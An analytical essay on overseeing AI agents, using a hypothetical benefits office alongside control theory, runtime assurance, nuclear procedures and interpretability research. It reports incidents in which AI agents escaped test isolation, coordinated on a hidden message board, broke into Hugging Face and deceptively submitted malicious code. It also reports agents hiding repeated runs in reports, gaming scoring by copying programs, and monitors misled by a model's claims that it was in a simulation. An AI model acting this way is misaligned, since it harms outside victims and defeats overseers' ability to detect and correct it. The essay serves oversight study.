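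Specific questions can give reviewers something between a proof and an unaided judgement. *Into the Unknown* (2026) presents a benchmark of 15 open scientific problems for AI agents. The scientists who proposed the problems turned their own standards into specific questions for grading the results. One requirement is that every number in an agent's paper trace back to an entry in its logs. A benefits reviewer could use similar questions, such as whether each sum in a refusal letter appears in the claimant's documents. A decision could pass all these checks and still be bad, but the reviewer would have more time for the parts that need judgement.

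### Research that experts had to judge

An office might ask its AI agents to find out why appeals have risen and receive a long, confidently worded report. The office can't verify that report with a proof checker such as Lean. Two studies of AI agents doing AI research suggest how much work it could take to judge such a report.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training a language model. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after the researchers accounted for its slower training. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

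Even with a numerical score, the results of this task were not easy to check, because both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If scores vary by about one point from run to run, for example, the best of 20 identical runs will on average be nearly two points above the true figure. Fable 5's working notes described the repeats as a way "to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Both reports also exaggerated how new the methods were. The researchers therefore had to check every result themselves.

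Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, relied on experts from the beginning. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the AI model. The unpublished papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, giving one a two and the other a one on a scale of one to six. One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that none could.

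The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. But they could also judge the work unusually well, because they had spent months on the same questions. Each review took days, so the study covers only two papers. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team spent over a hundred more hours analysing the agents' logs to understand why the agents had failed.

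AI reviewers would be cheaper, and the study gives some reason for hope. The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised, but it mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints, and the agents gave both similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues caution that they can't establish how accurate the AI reviews were, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would also never have recommended acceptance, just as a monitor that flagged all 10,000 benefits decisions would catch every dangerous one. To measure a reviewer's accuracy, researchers have to test it on good work as well.

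### How the break-ins of 2026 came to light

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Some of the break-ins went unnoticed for months, even though these companies employ many experts and record almost everything their agents do.

The largest involved OpenAI. Agents that it had meant to keep apart, and off the internet, found ways to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident report by OpenAI describes several earlier chances to notice. An internal team had seen agents using a makeshift message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. These are the main alarms that followed:

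| Date | What set off the alarm | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected unusual network activity | Traced it to agents in a hacking test, and let the test continue |
| 5 July | A software service had failed under heavy use by the agents | Found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down, fixed the flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
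| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity on internal accounts | Stopped the tests, and on 20 July found evidence linking its agents to the break-in |

On 27 June the staff had detected something odd and isolated it to one test. They even knew about the message board, but they did not recognise the activity as dangerous enough to stop. A better alarm would not have helped, because they had already noticed the activity.

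The people who handled the warnings shouldn't be judged too harshly. The agents were supposed to be hacking, so a warning about hacking would have seemed less alarming than usual, and OpenAI's report doesn't include the number of harmless warnings they handled that month. The company does concede that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

Detection also failed during the break-in itself. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test, and that the company learned of the break-in about a week late. By then, Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its products on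 records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company had left such safeguards out of the test to measure what the models could do.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner, with help from AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model sorts the company's many security signals to separate real threats from daily noise, and that a combination of signals revealed the attack. Hugging Face did not yet know who was behind it or which model they were using, but it could still close the entry points and replace the stolen passwords because it knew which of its systems the attacker had reached.

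OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the resulting review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The tests had an open internet connection by mistake, although the models had been told there was none. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

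In one of these incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. The library's automatic checks quickly detected the program and removed it after about an hour, without any information about the test or the model's reasons. By then, 15 real systems had run it.

The review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting records for outside investigators, because its original search had left out a set of runs that also had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude read. Even at ten minutes each, people would have needed about 770 working years to read them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

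Other organisations had similar cases. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions one at Meta, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported one from its own tests on 4 August. These are only the break-ins that somebody found, so they can't show how long the average break-in goes unnoticed. Including undiscovered ones would make the average longer.

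Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did well. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, the most worrying of the three. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

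People at Anthropic had made much the same mistake in July, when the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After more experiments, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real, and that the company should have relied less on what the models wrote. A benefits reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before looking at the claimant's documents risks being misled in the same way.

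### Why investigators needed AI to read the logs

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine how its agents had behaved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They spent six days at the company's offices with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Reading the messages alone, at 15 seconds each, would have taken one person nearly 300 hours, and many messages made little sense without the surrounding transcripts.

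So the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to check properly. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The investigators caught these errors but expect they missed others.

In the most revealing error, the AI analyst that read the transcript did not make clear that one of the attacking agents had been deceptive. The agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. A second analyst suggested that the first might have made this behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the agent had "approval from the board". The board was the message board where the agents were planning the attack, so the approval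 came from other attackers.

The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. A different model might have been safer, although even models from different companies may share some blind spots.

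The investigators still had good reason to use AI. They say their work would have been completely infeasible without it in the time available, and Hugging Face used AI to work through its own log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. But if a benefits office used AI agents to read its other agents' logs, its reviewers would still have to check a sample of that work, and they would need to understand the logs well enough to notice when a summary had left out the important part.

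### Slow drift

Alarms usually respond to a sudden change or a single bad event, but some failures produce neither. OpenAI discovered only in a later review that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack had cheated on tasks more often as their training went on. One agent, for example, obtained a program it was supposed to recreate and copied it, and the automatic scoring rewarded this as a success.

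The benefits office could drift in the same way. Suppose it refuses 20% of its 50,000 weekly claims, and an alarm sounds if the rate changes by more than one percentage point in a week. That threshold is reasonable because chance alone will hardly ever cause such a jump. But if the rate rises by 0.1 points a week, the alarm won't sound, and after two years the office will be refusing about 5,200 more claims a week than when it started.

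Factories have long used cumulative sum charts to catch this kind of change. The analyst compares each week's rate with a fixed baseline rather than with the previous week's rate. If the rate is above 20.25%, the analyst adds the excess to a running total. If it is lower, the analyst subtracts the shortfall, but never takes the total below zero. The allowance of 0.25 points absorbs ordinary variation. An alarm set to sound when the total passes two points will catch the drift in the ninth week, when the refusal rate is only 20.9%.

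This works only for a figure that somebody tracks, and perhaps nobody tracks, for example, how much influence claimants have over the rules. The baseline can also drift. Refusals may rise for a good reason, such as a new law, so the office will want to update its baseline from time to time. If it does so every January and the rate rises by only 0.2 points a year, the excess will never exceed the allowance, even though after ten years the office will be refusing 1,000 more people a week.

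One remedy is to keep a set of old claims that human staff decided before the agents arrived, and have each new version of the agents decide them again. The claims and the law stay the same, so if a new version refuses more of them than earlier versions did, the agents have changed. Somebody must still be able to judge whether the old decisions were right. According to Infocom, researchers from several leading AI companies have warned that as people withdraw from AI research, they may lose the chance to notice problems and the skill to fix them.

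## Stopping and correcting the system

When someone in the benefits office notices that people are wrongly losing their income, they must either act at once or find the cause first. Acting at once may take much less knowledge.

### Undoing a change before explaining it

Suppose a new version of the agents wrongly stops 200 payments a day by marking them "awaiting documents", so the database's cap on stop orders doesn't apply. An analyst notices after three days, when 600 people have gone without money. If the manager can restore the previous version in one more day, the total is 800. If engineers instead take ten days to find and fix the cause, the total is 2,600.

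A manager who rolls back doesn't need to know what is wrong with the new version. They do need some reason to think that the update caused the trouble, and they could be mistaken. If the fault is really in the database, the rollback achieves nothing, the engineers start a day late, and 2,800 people lose a payment. Let q be the chance that the rollback works. The expected number of people harmed is then:

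800q + 2,800(1 − q)

This is below 2,600 whenever q is above 0.1, so rolling back first is the better choice if it has more than a one in ten chance of working and does no damage of its own.

If parliament raised the benefit last month and the previous version still uses the old rates, a rollback would underpay everybody. The manager therefore has to predict how the old version will behave under today's rules. A rollback also doesn't correct past payments. The office still has to find the 800 people and send them their money, so it needs a record of which version made each decision. The engineers still have to find the fault eventually, or the next update may bring it back.

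### How aircraft stay safe under a controller nobody has verified

Runtime assurance is a way to keep a machine safe when nobody can guarantee that its usual controller will. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces it with the rescue of an F-16 in May 2016. A student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

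The usual controller, which can be a person or a neural network, proposes a command many times a second. A monitor uses the aircraft's position and speed to calculate whether the aircraft could still escape danger after carrying out the command. If it could, the command goes through unchanged; otherwise, a switching rule hands control to a fallback simple enough for engineers to have verified beforehand. In the F-16, the fallback could perform only one manoeuvre, and the system didn't need to determine why the pilot had stopped flying.

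The switch has to happen before anything goes wrong, so Hobbs and colleagues distinguish allowed states from safe ones. A state is safe only if the available controls can keep the machine in allowed states from then on. A car moving at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't safe because no driver could stop in time.

Suppose a drone must stay at least 20 metres behind another, can approach it at up to 10 metres a second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to lose all of its closing speed. If the monitor checks the gap every half second, the drone may close another 5 metres before the next check, so the fallback must take over once the gap is down to 35 metres. With a check every two seconds, it would have to take over at 50 metres.

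In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA used a computer proof assistant to verify a similar example for uncrewed aircraft. Their general proof has three parts. First, the system must start in a safe state. Second, while the untrusted controller is in charge, the system must stay safe from one check to the next, and must be in a condition the fallback can handle whenever the monitor orders a switch. Third, from any such condition, the fallback must keep the system safe for as long as the fallback runs. An engineer can establish all this without knowing how the controller works internally, as long as its commands stay within known limits, such as a maximum speed.

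According to Hobbs and colleagues, verifying the safety system gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the controller changes. This is a big advantage when the controller is an AI. Engineers do need a good model of the aircraft, because the safety guarantee no longer holds if the real aircraft brakes more slowly than the model predicts.

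Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for a verified fallback controller too. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are computers that control physical machines.) In their design, a checking program stores one plan it has already found safe, such as pulling a car over and stopping. At each step, the unverified controllers propose a new plan, which the program simulates. The program adopts the new plan only if the machine would stay safe indefinitely, and otherwise follows the stored one. In one simulation, neural networks steering F-16s let two of them collide. With the checks in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart. But the checking program still needs an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

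The benefits office could copy much of this. Its monitor would examine every decision that stops or cuts a payment, and its fallback would be to keep paying last month's amount until a caseworker has read the file. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a "safe state" but doesn't define it, and this fallback would be a reasonable one for existing claimants. New claimants have no previous payment to continue, so they might get a flat emergency payment instead.

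The difference between an allowed state and a safe one applies here too. A claimant with €50 in the bank, rent due on Friday and a two-week wait for an appeal hasn't lost their home, but is in much the same position as the car by the wall. The appeal would come too late, so the fallback has to start before Friday. The office would have trouble proving that this is enough, because it has nothing like the equations that describe an aircraft's flight. It can guarantee that it sends the payment, but whether the claimant keeps the flat also depends on a landlord, a bank and perhaps a court.

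### What nuclear operators do before they know what is wrong

Nuclear engineers adopted a similar approach after the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. The President's Commission on the accident found that mechanical faults started it and human errors made it much worse. A stuck valve was letting cooling water escape, but the operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and cut back the supply of new water. According to BTW Media, the level no longer reliably indicated how much water the reactor held, because the system now contained both water and steam.

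Until then, according to *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016), operators had to diagnose an accident before they could find the right instructions for it, so a wrong diagnosis led them to follow the wrong instructions.

*Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985), a review by the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the newer approach. Operators first check a short list of critical safety functions, such as stopping the nuclear reaction and carrying heat away from the core. If one is failing, they restore it straight away and identify the accident afterwards. Their action only has to protect the function until somebody has worked out what happened, even if it isn't the best one for that particular accident.

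The IAEA argues, in part, that equipment faults and human errors can combine in far too many ways for anyone to write instructions for each combination, but that only a limited number of plant conditions call for different actions. An operator can therefore use a summary that groups together accidents that need the same response, even if their causes differ.

Some plants kept both kinds of procedure. In one country, the operators followed instructions for the accident they had diagnosed, while a technical adviser watched the overall state of the plant. If the plant's state crossed certain limits, the adviser ordered the operators to abandon their diagnosis and restore the safety functions. This is close to runtime assurance, with the operators as the unverified controller.

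Engineers still had to understand the plant in detail to write the new procedures. They listed the events that could start an accident, calculated how the plant would respond to each, and checked that restoring one function would do little harm to the others. After the change, engineers did most of this work in their offices over months, rather than leaving operators to do it in the control room within minutes.

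According to *Task HF4*, the American nuclear regulator's account of its work on procedures, the NRC began checking the upgraded procedures in 1984 and by 1986 was warning that many plants weren't developing them properly. Wood-Leaver and Associates' *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* also warns that different accidents can have similar symptoms, so a response based on symptoms alone may be ineffective.

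Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, analysed 38 training simulator runs at two plants to test how well crews coped with such problems. In one emergency, after crews regained the water supply that removes heat from the reactor, they had to return to an earlier procedure, and some of its steps would have cut the supply off again. Most crews realised this and skipped those steps. In another emergency, some crews couldn't reach the instructions they needed by following the procedures in order.

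In each type of emergency, roughly one crew in ten had difficulty finding the source of the problem and dealing with it. The researchers deliberately picked difficult emergencies, so the figure for ordinary accidents is probably lower. They concluded that the procedures had greatly reduced the need for diagnosis during an accident but hadn't removed it.

For the benefits office, the most important function might be paying every existing claimant on time. If payments stopped in large numbers, staff would restore last month's amounts first and investigate later. But if the agents had correctly frozen the payments because criminals had replaced thousands of claimants' bank details, restoring them would send the money to the criminals. Somebody has to think of this case in advance so that the procedure includes a check for recent changes to bank details.

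### Whether a controller must contain a model

These examples seem to conflict with a well-known theorem. The title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, appears to imply that nobody could control a benefits office full of AI agents without a model of it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which discusses whether people can control AI at all, quotes the theorem as proof that controlling a system requires a model of it.

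In the proof, S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, which depends on both. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero if the outcome is always the same.

In any given state, all the actions the best possible regulator takes must lead to the same outcome. If some led to outcome A and others to outcome B, and A was at least as common as B overall, the regulator could make outcomes more predictable by always producing A in that state, so it wouldn't be the best possible one. It can therefore drop all but one of its actions in each state without changing the outcome. This leaves a rule with exactly one action for each state, R = h(S). Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

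Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only the simplest of the best regulators. They acknowledge this in the paper, where they call the best regulators that aren't models "unnecessarily complex", but the title leaves out this restriction.

They also use "model" in a very weak sense. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golf green sloped so that every ball rolls into the hole. A player who always holds the putter at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator of the simplest kind. The angle counts as a function of the hole's position, because a constant is a function, but it holds no information about the hole. Thobani raises the same objection to a stricter theorem from control theory, using the example of a bicycle's suspension spring, whose length follows the bumps in the road but doesn't predict them.

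The theorem also defines success oddly, because it counts a regulator as "good" if the outcome is predictable, even when the outcome is bad. A commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 post by John Wentworth, gives the example of a town whose streets tend to fill up with rubbish. A regulator that tries to clean them will sometimes fail, so the outcome varies. One that does nothing counts as "good" because the streets are full of rubbish every time. Wentworth replied that the mathematics can be adapted to reward good outcomes instead, but agreed that the original proof doesn't do this.

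Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, have since proved a theorem that does cover every good regulator. Whenever a device keeps a system within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently interpret the device's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings. But those beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer's choices, so an office can't use the theorem to work out how much its overseers need to know.

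Wentworth's own version is more useful for that purpose. In it, a regulator has to store information before it learns which of many tasks it will face. If every difference in the system would matter for some task, the regulator has to store everything it can learn about the system. If it faces only one task, it can store much less. Similarly, an overseer whose only response is to switch to last month's payments needs to know little more than when to do it, while one who wants to correct 50 kinds of error in 50 different ways has to be able to tell them apart.

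### What can grow must be visible and steerable

Control theory can also specify which parts of a system an overseer may safely ignore. Say the benefits office has 1,000 more overdue claims than normal. If nobody acts, this excess grows by a factor of 1.2 each week, because people who have heard nothing apply again. Each week, the manager orders enough overtime to clear a number of claims equal to 90% of the current excess. If xₜ is the excess in week t, then:

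xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − 0.9xₜ = 0.3xₜ

The excess falls from 1,000 to 300, then 90, then 27. Without the overtime, it would have risen to 1,728 by the third week. The manager doesn't need to know the growth factor precisely, since the same policy would shrink the excess for any factor below 1.9. The manager still has a model of the backlog, but an extremely rough one.

The office also has 100 false entries in its shared records, which nobody counts. If routine updates correct half of them each week, there will probably be none left after ten weeks, and the manager was right not to worry about them. But if agents copy false entries into new files and the number grows by 10% a week, the office will have around 11,700 after 50 weeks, even though the weekly backlog figures may have looked excellent all year.

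Engineers have proved a general version of this for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. A controller can settle such a system if and only if everything that would otherwise persist or grow shows up in the measurements (detectability) and responds to the controls (stabilisability). The controller doesn't need to measure or influence anything that dies away by itself.

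An overseer can therefore leave much of the system unexamined, but somebody must check each hidden part at least once to find out whether it grows, and again when the system changes. A new agent that copies records more freely could unintentionally turn a factor of 0.5 into 1.1. A real office also isn't linear. False entries can't outnumber the files, for example, and a backlog ignored for long enough may cause a political crisis rather than keep growing by a steady 20%.

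Late information can turn a good correction into a harmful one. If the backlog figures reach the manager two weeks late, the rule becomes:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − 0.9xₜ₋₂

The manager now keeps ordering overtime for a backlog that has already cleared, then cuts staff just as claims build up again. The swings grow by about 14% a week on average. Ordering overtime for only 25% of the reported excess would work, though slowly. So an overseer with old information should usually make small corrections, or get newer information before making larger ones.

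### Steering without being able to explain

People can also learn to control a system without being able to explain it. In *On the Relationship Between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984), Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked volunteers to manage a simulated sugar factory. In each round, the volunteers chose how many workers to employ, and tried to keep production at 9,000 tons. They didn't know the rule, which was as follows, with workers in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons:

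output = 2 × workers − previous output + a random −1, 0 or 1

The rule is awkward because the effect of a decision depends on the previous round. Ignoring the random part, a manager who responds to an output of 6,000 tons by hiring 900 workers gets 12,000 tons. If the manager keeps 900 workers, output falls back to 6,000 tons and keeps alternating between the two.

With practice, the volunteers got significantly better at hitting the target, but no better at answering written questions about how the factory worked. Teaching them about the factory improved their answers but not their control of it. Control did improve when people were taught and also had to explain their decisions aloud as they worked.

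Many psychologists took such results as evidence that people learn control unconsciously. Axel Buchner, Joachim Funke and Berry herself offered a more ordinary explanation in *Negative Correlations Between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (1995). A good manager reaches 9,000 tons quickly and stays near it, and so sees fewer of the factory's possible situations than a bad manager, whose output swings widely. The questions covered many different situations, so the bad manager had more chances to learn the answers. In two experiments, people who controlled the system well did see fewer different changes of state, and people who saw more of them scored better on the questions, though the effects held only under certain conditions.

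I find no reason in either account to use a written exam as the main test of an overseer, and Buchner's explanation also gives some reason to worry about good overseers.

A reviewer in a well-run benefits office mostly sees ordinary days, and may be good at keeping things normal without knowing what to do when something goes wrong. The office can find out by simulating a crisis and watching how reviewers respond.

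### Explaining without knowing where to intervene

Engineers can learn where something occurs inside a system without learning where to change it. Peter Hase and colleagues found a clear case of this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a paper on correcting facts in language models.

At the time, researchers often located a fact with a method called causal tracing. They gave the model a phrase such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and scrambled its internal representation of "Space Needle" so that it no longer completed the phrase with "Seattle". Then they restored the original activity one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brought back "Seattle", they concluded that the fact was probably stored around that layer and should be edited there.

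Hase and colleagues tested that last step, mainly on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is tiny by today's standards. They edited facts at different layers and compared the results with the tracing. For replacing one fact with another, the tracing gave essentially no guidance about the best layer to edit. Using a layer that tended to work well for all facts gave better results.

Later work suggests that mechanistic understanding is more useful. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which parts of a model to edit. Edits to the parts that look up a fact lasted better than edits to parts chosen mainly for their effect on the output, both when people rephrased the question and when they tried to retrain the old fact. Anthropic also changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour by suppressing its recognition of tests, though this may have had side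 effects on its reasoning. Knowing how a model works inside can therefore improve an intervention, but engineers have to test the intervention itself.

The same is true of a whole office. When an engineer traces wrongful refusals to an agent that returns a blank for dates of birth in an unfamiliar format, it may be quicker and safer to change the online form so that everyone enters dates the same way than to retrain the agent.

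### When intervention fails

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to a 2013 US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order against the firm, a technician had forgotten to install new trading software on one of Knight's eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on a program Knight stopped using in 2003. The old program was still on the eighth server, and when the market opened it began sending orders without keeping track of how many it had already filled.

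Before trading began, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error and the old program's name, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the losses started, Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. That left the old program on those servers too, and incoming orders activated it.

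This rollback did damage of its own. The engineers didn't know how the old software would respond to the new orders, and had no time to find out. Disconnecting the system from the market would have required less understanding, but the SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff when a serious problem developed.

An overseer may also have nothing to switch to. If the benefits office turns off its agents and relies on its 20 reviewers, who can together handle 500 files a day, 9,500 new claims a day will pile up. After two working weeks the backlog will be 95,000, which would take the reviewers 190 working days to clear even if no new claims came in. A manager facing that backlog may leave a faulty system running, and a society that depends on AI could be similarly reluctant to turn it off.

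A fallback can also be written down but not kept ready for use. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, American inspectors surveyed nuclear plants' guidelines for responding to reactor core damage. Lochbaum reports that every plant had them, but only 60% had practised using them in emergency exercises and only 47% had formal controls to keep them up to date. At the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, the guidelines relied on equipment to remove explosive hydrogen, but the owner had stopped testing and maintaining that equipment.

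Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that overseers' skills can decay in the same way, and there is some evidence of this from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to help spot growths in the bowel. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they examined patients without it, they found one in only 22.4%. The study didn't assign patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only a few months.

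Benefits reviewers could lose their skill more easily than experienced doctors, because a doctor still performs the examination, while a reviewer may only read the agents' conclusion and agree. Recording their own view before they see the agents' decision would keep reviewers in practice and might help them catch mistakes. Doing this for five of their 25 daily files would take little time and would give the office 100 independent decisions a day to compare with the agents'. The office could also switch to its fallback for a morning twice a year, without telling staff the date in advance, and measure how long it takes to send the first correct payment.

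## Deciding when the inner workings must be understood

Rollbacks and fallbacks help only while a mistake can still be corrected. If somebody loses their home because of a mistake by the benefits agents, restoring last week's version won't get it back. Before letting the agents make a decision like that, a director may want to know how they will make it, and whether anyone can know that without examining their inner workings.

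### What full understanding would be

A language model processes text through a series of layers, many of which contain thousands of small units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers the model holds at that point. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers read. For an input x, a layer with n neurons adds:

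a₁(x)w₁ + a₂(x)w₂ + … + aₙ(x)wₙ

Here aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its fixed list.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what each neuron is for. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts interact to produce behaviour. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls an early comparison of mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

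A full account of a benefits agent's inner workings would cover every part that affects a decision, what each part responds to, and how the parts combine. Engineers could use it to work out what the agent would do with a kind of file it had never received. Nobody has an account like this for any large language model.

### Why good behaviour may not settle it

Suppose one of the agents picks out wages in bank statements. It may have learned to look for payments from an employer, or for equal amounts that arrive on the same day each week. For three years both rules would have given the same answers. Then a river floods a town, and a charity pays each of 4,000 families €150 every Friday. An agent that looks for employers ignores this money, but one that looks for regular amounts treats it as undeclared wages and stops the families' benefits.

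The three good years can't tell the director which agent the office has. Bayes' rule gives the odds of one explanation against another after some evidence comes in:

odds after = odds before × P(results | employer rule) / P(results | regular-amount rule)

Both rules predict the same results for those three years, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. A director who first thought the two rules equally likely should still think so after ten million correct decisions. As with the agents' possible goals, the office needs either a case where the two rules predict different results or evidence from inside the agent.

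A tester could invent a file with weekly charity payments, but would have to think of it first. Engineers who looked inside the network and found a part that responded to regular amounts would know to invent such a file. I think this is the best argument for looking inside, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the whole network.

Many tests closely resemble a model's training data. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online essay, uses the example of a network that recognises forks. Testing it on a new fork of a similar design, from familiar angles, takes it only slightly beyond its training. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is a much harder test. According to the essay, most AI evaluations are close to the first case, while training a chatbot in the hope that it can run the world is close to the second.

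Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave well, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often changed their behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Some training carries over better. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of training older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. When they instead trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

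An overseer who saw only the test scores might have thought both methods worked. But the researchers found the difference by testing behaviour more widely, without having to understand the network's inner workings. Their results support testing in unfamiliar conditions at least as much as looking inside the network.

Broader tests are less useful if a system can recognise them. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, argues that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). If so, a model that is caught cheating less often may have become either more honest or harder to catch.

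Overseers have often relied on the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but that reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Tests still provide useful information. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often think about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, although one would expect the reverse. Models with better test scores also tended to do better outside the tests. So a director shouldn't assume that a model which notices tests must be hiding something worse, although its test score still won't accurately estimate how it behaves at work.

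### Why DeepMind changed its aim

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they had been disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own.

Much of that work relied on sparse autoencoders, which are separate, simpler networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few recognisable "features", such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how the method raised hopes in 2023 and then disappointed people. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and a feature researchers had labelled "God" might also respond to text unrelated to religion.

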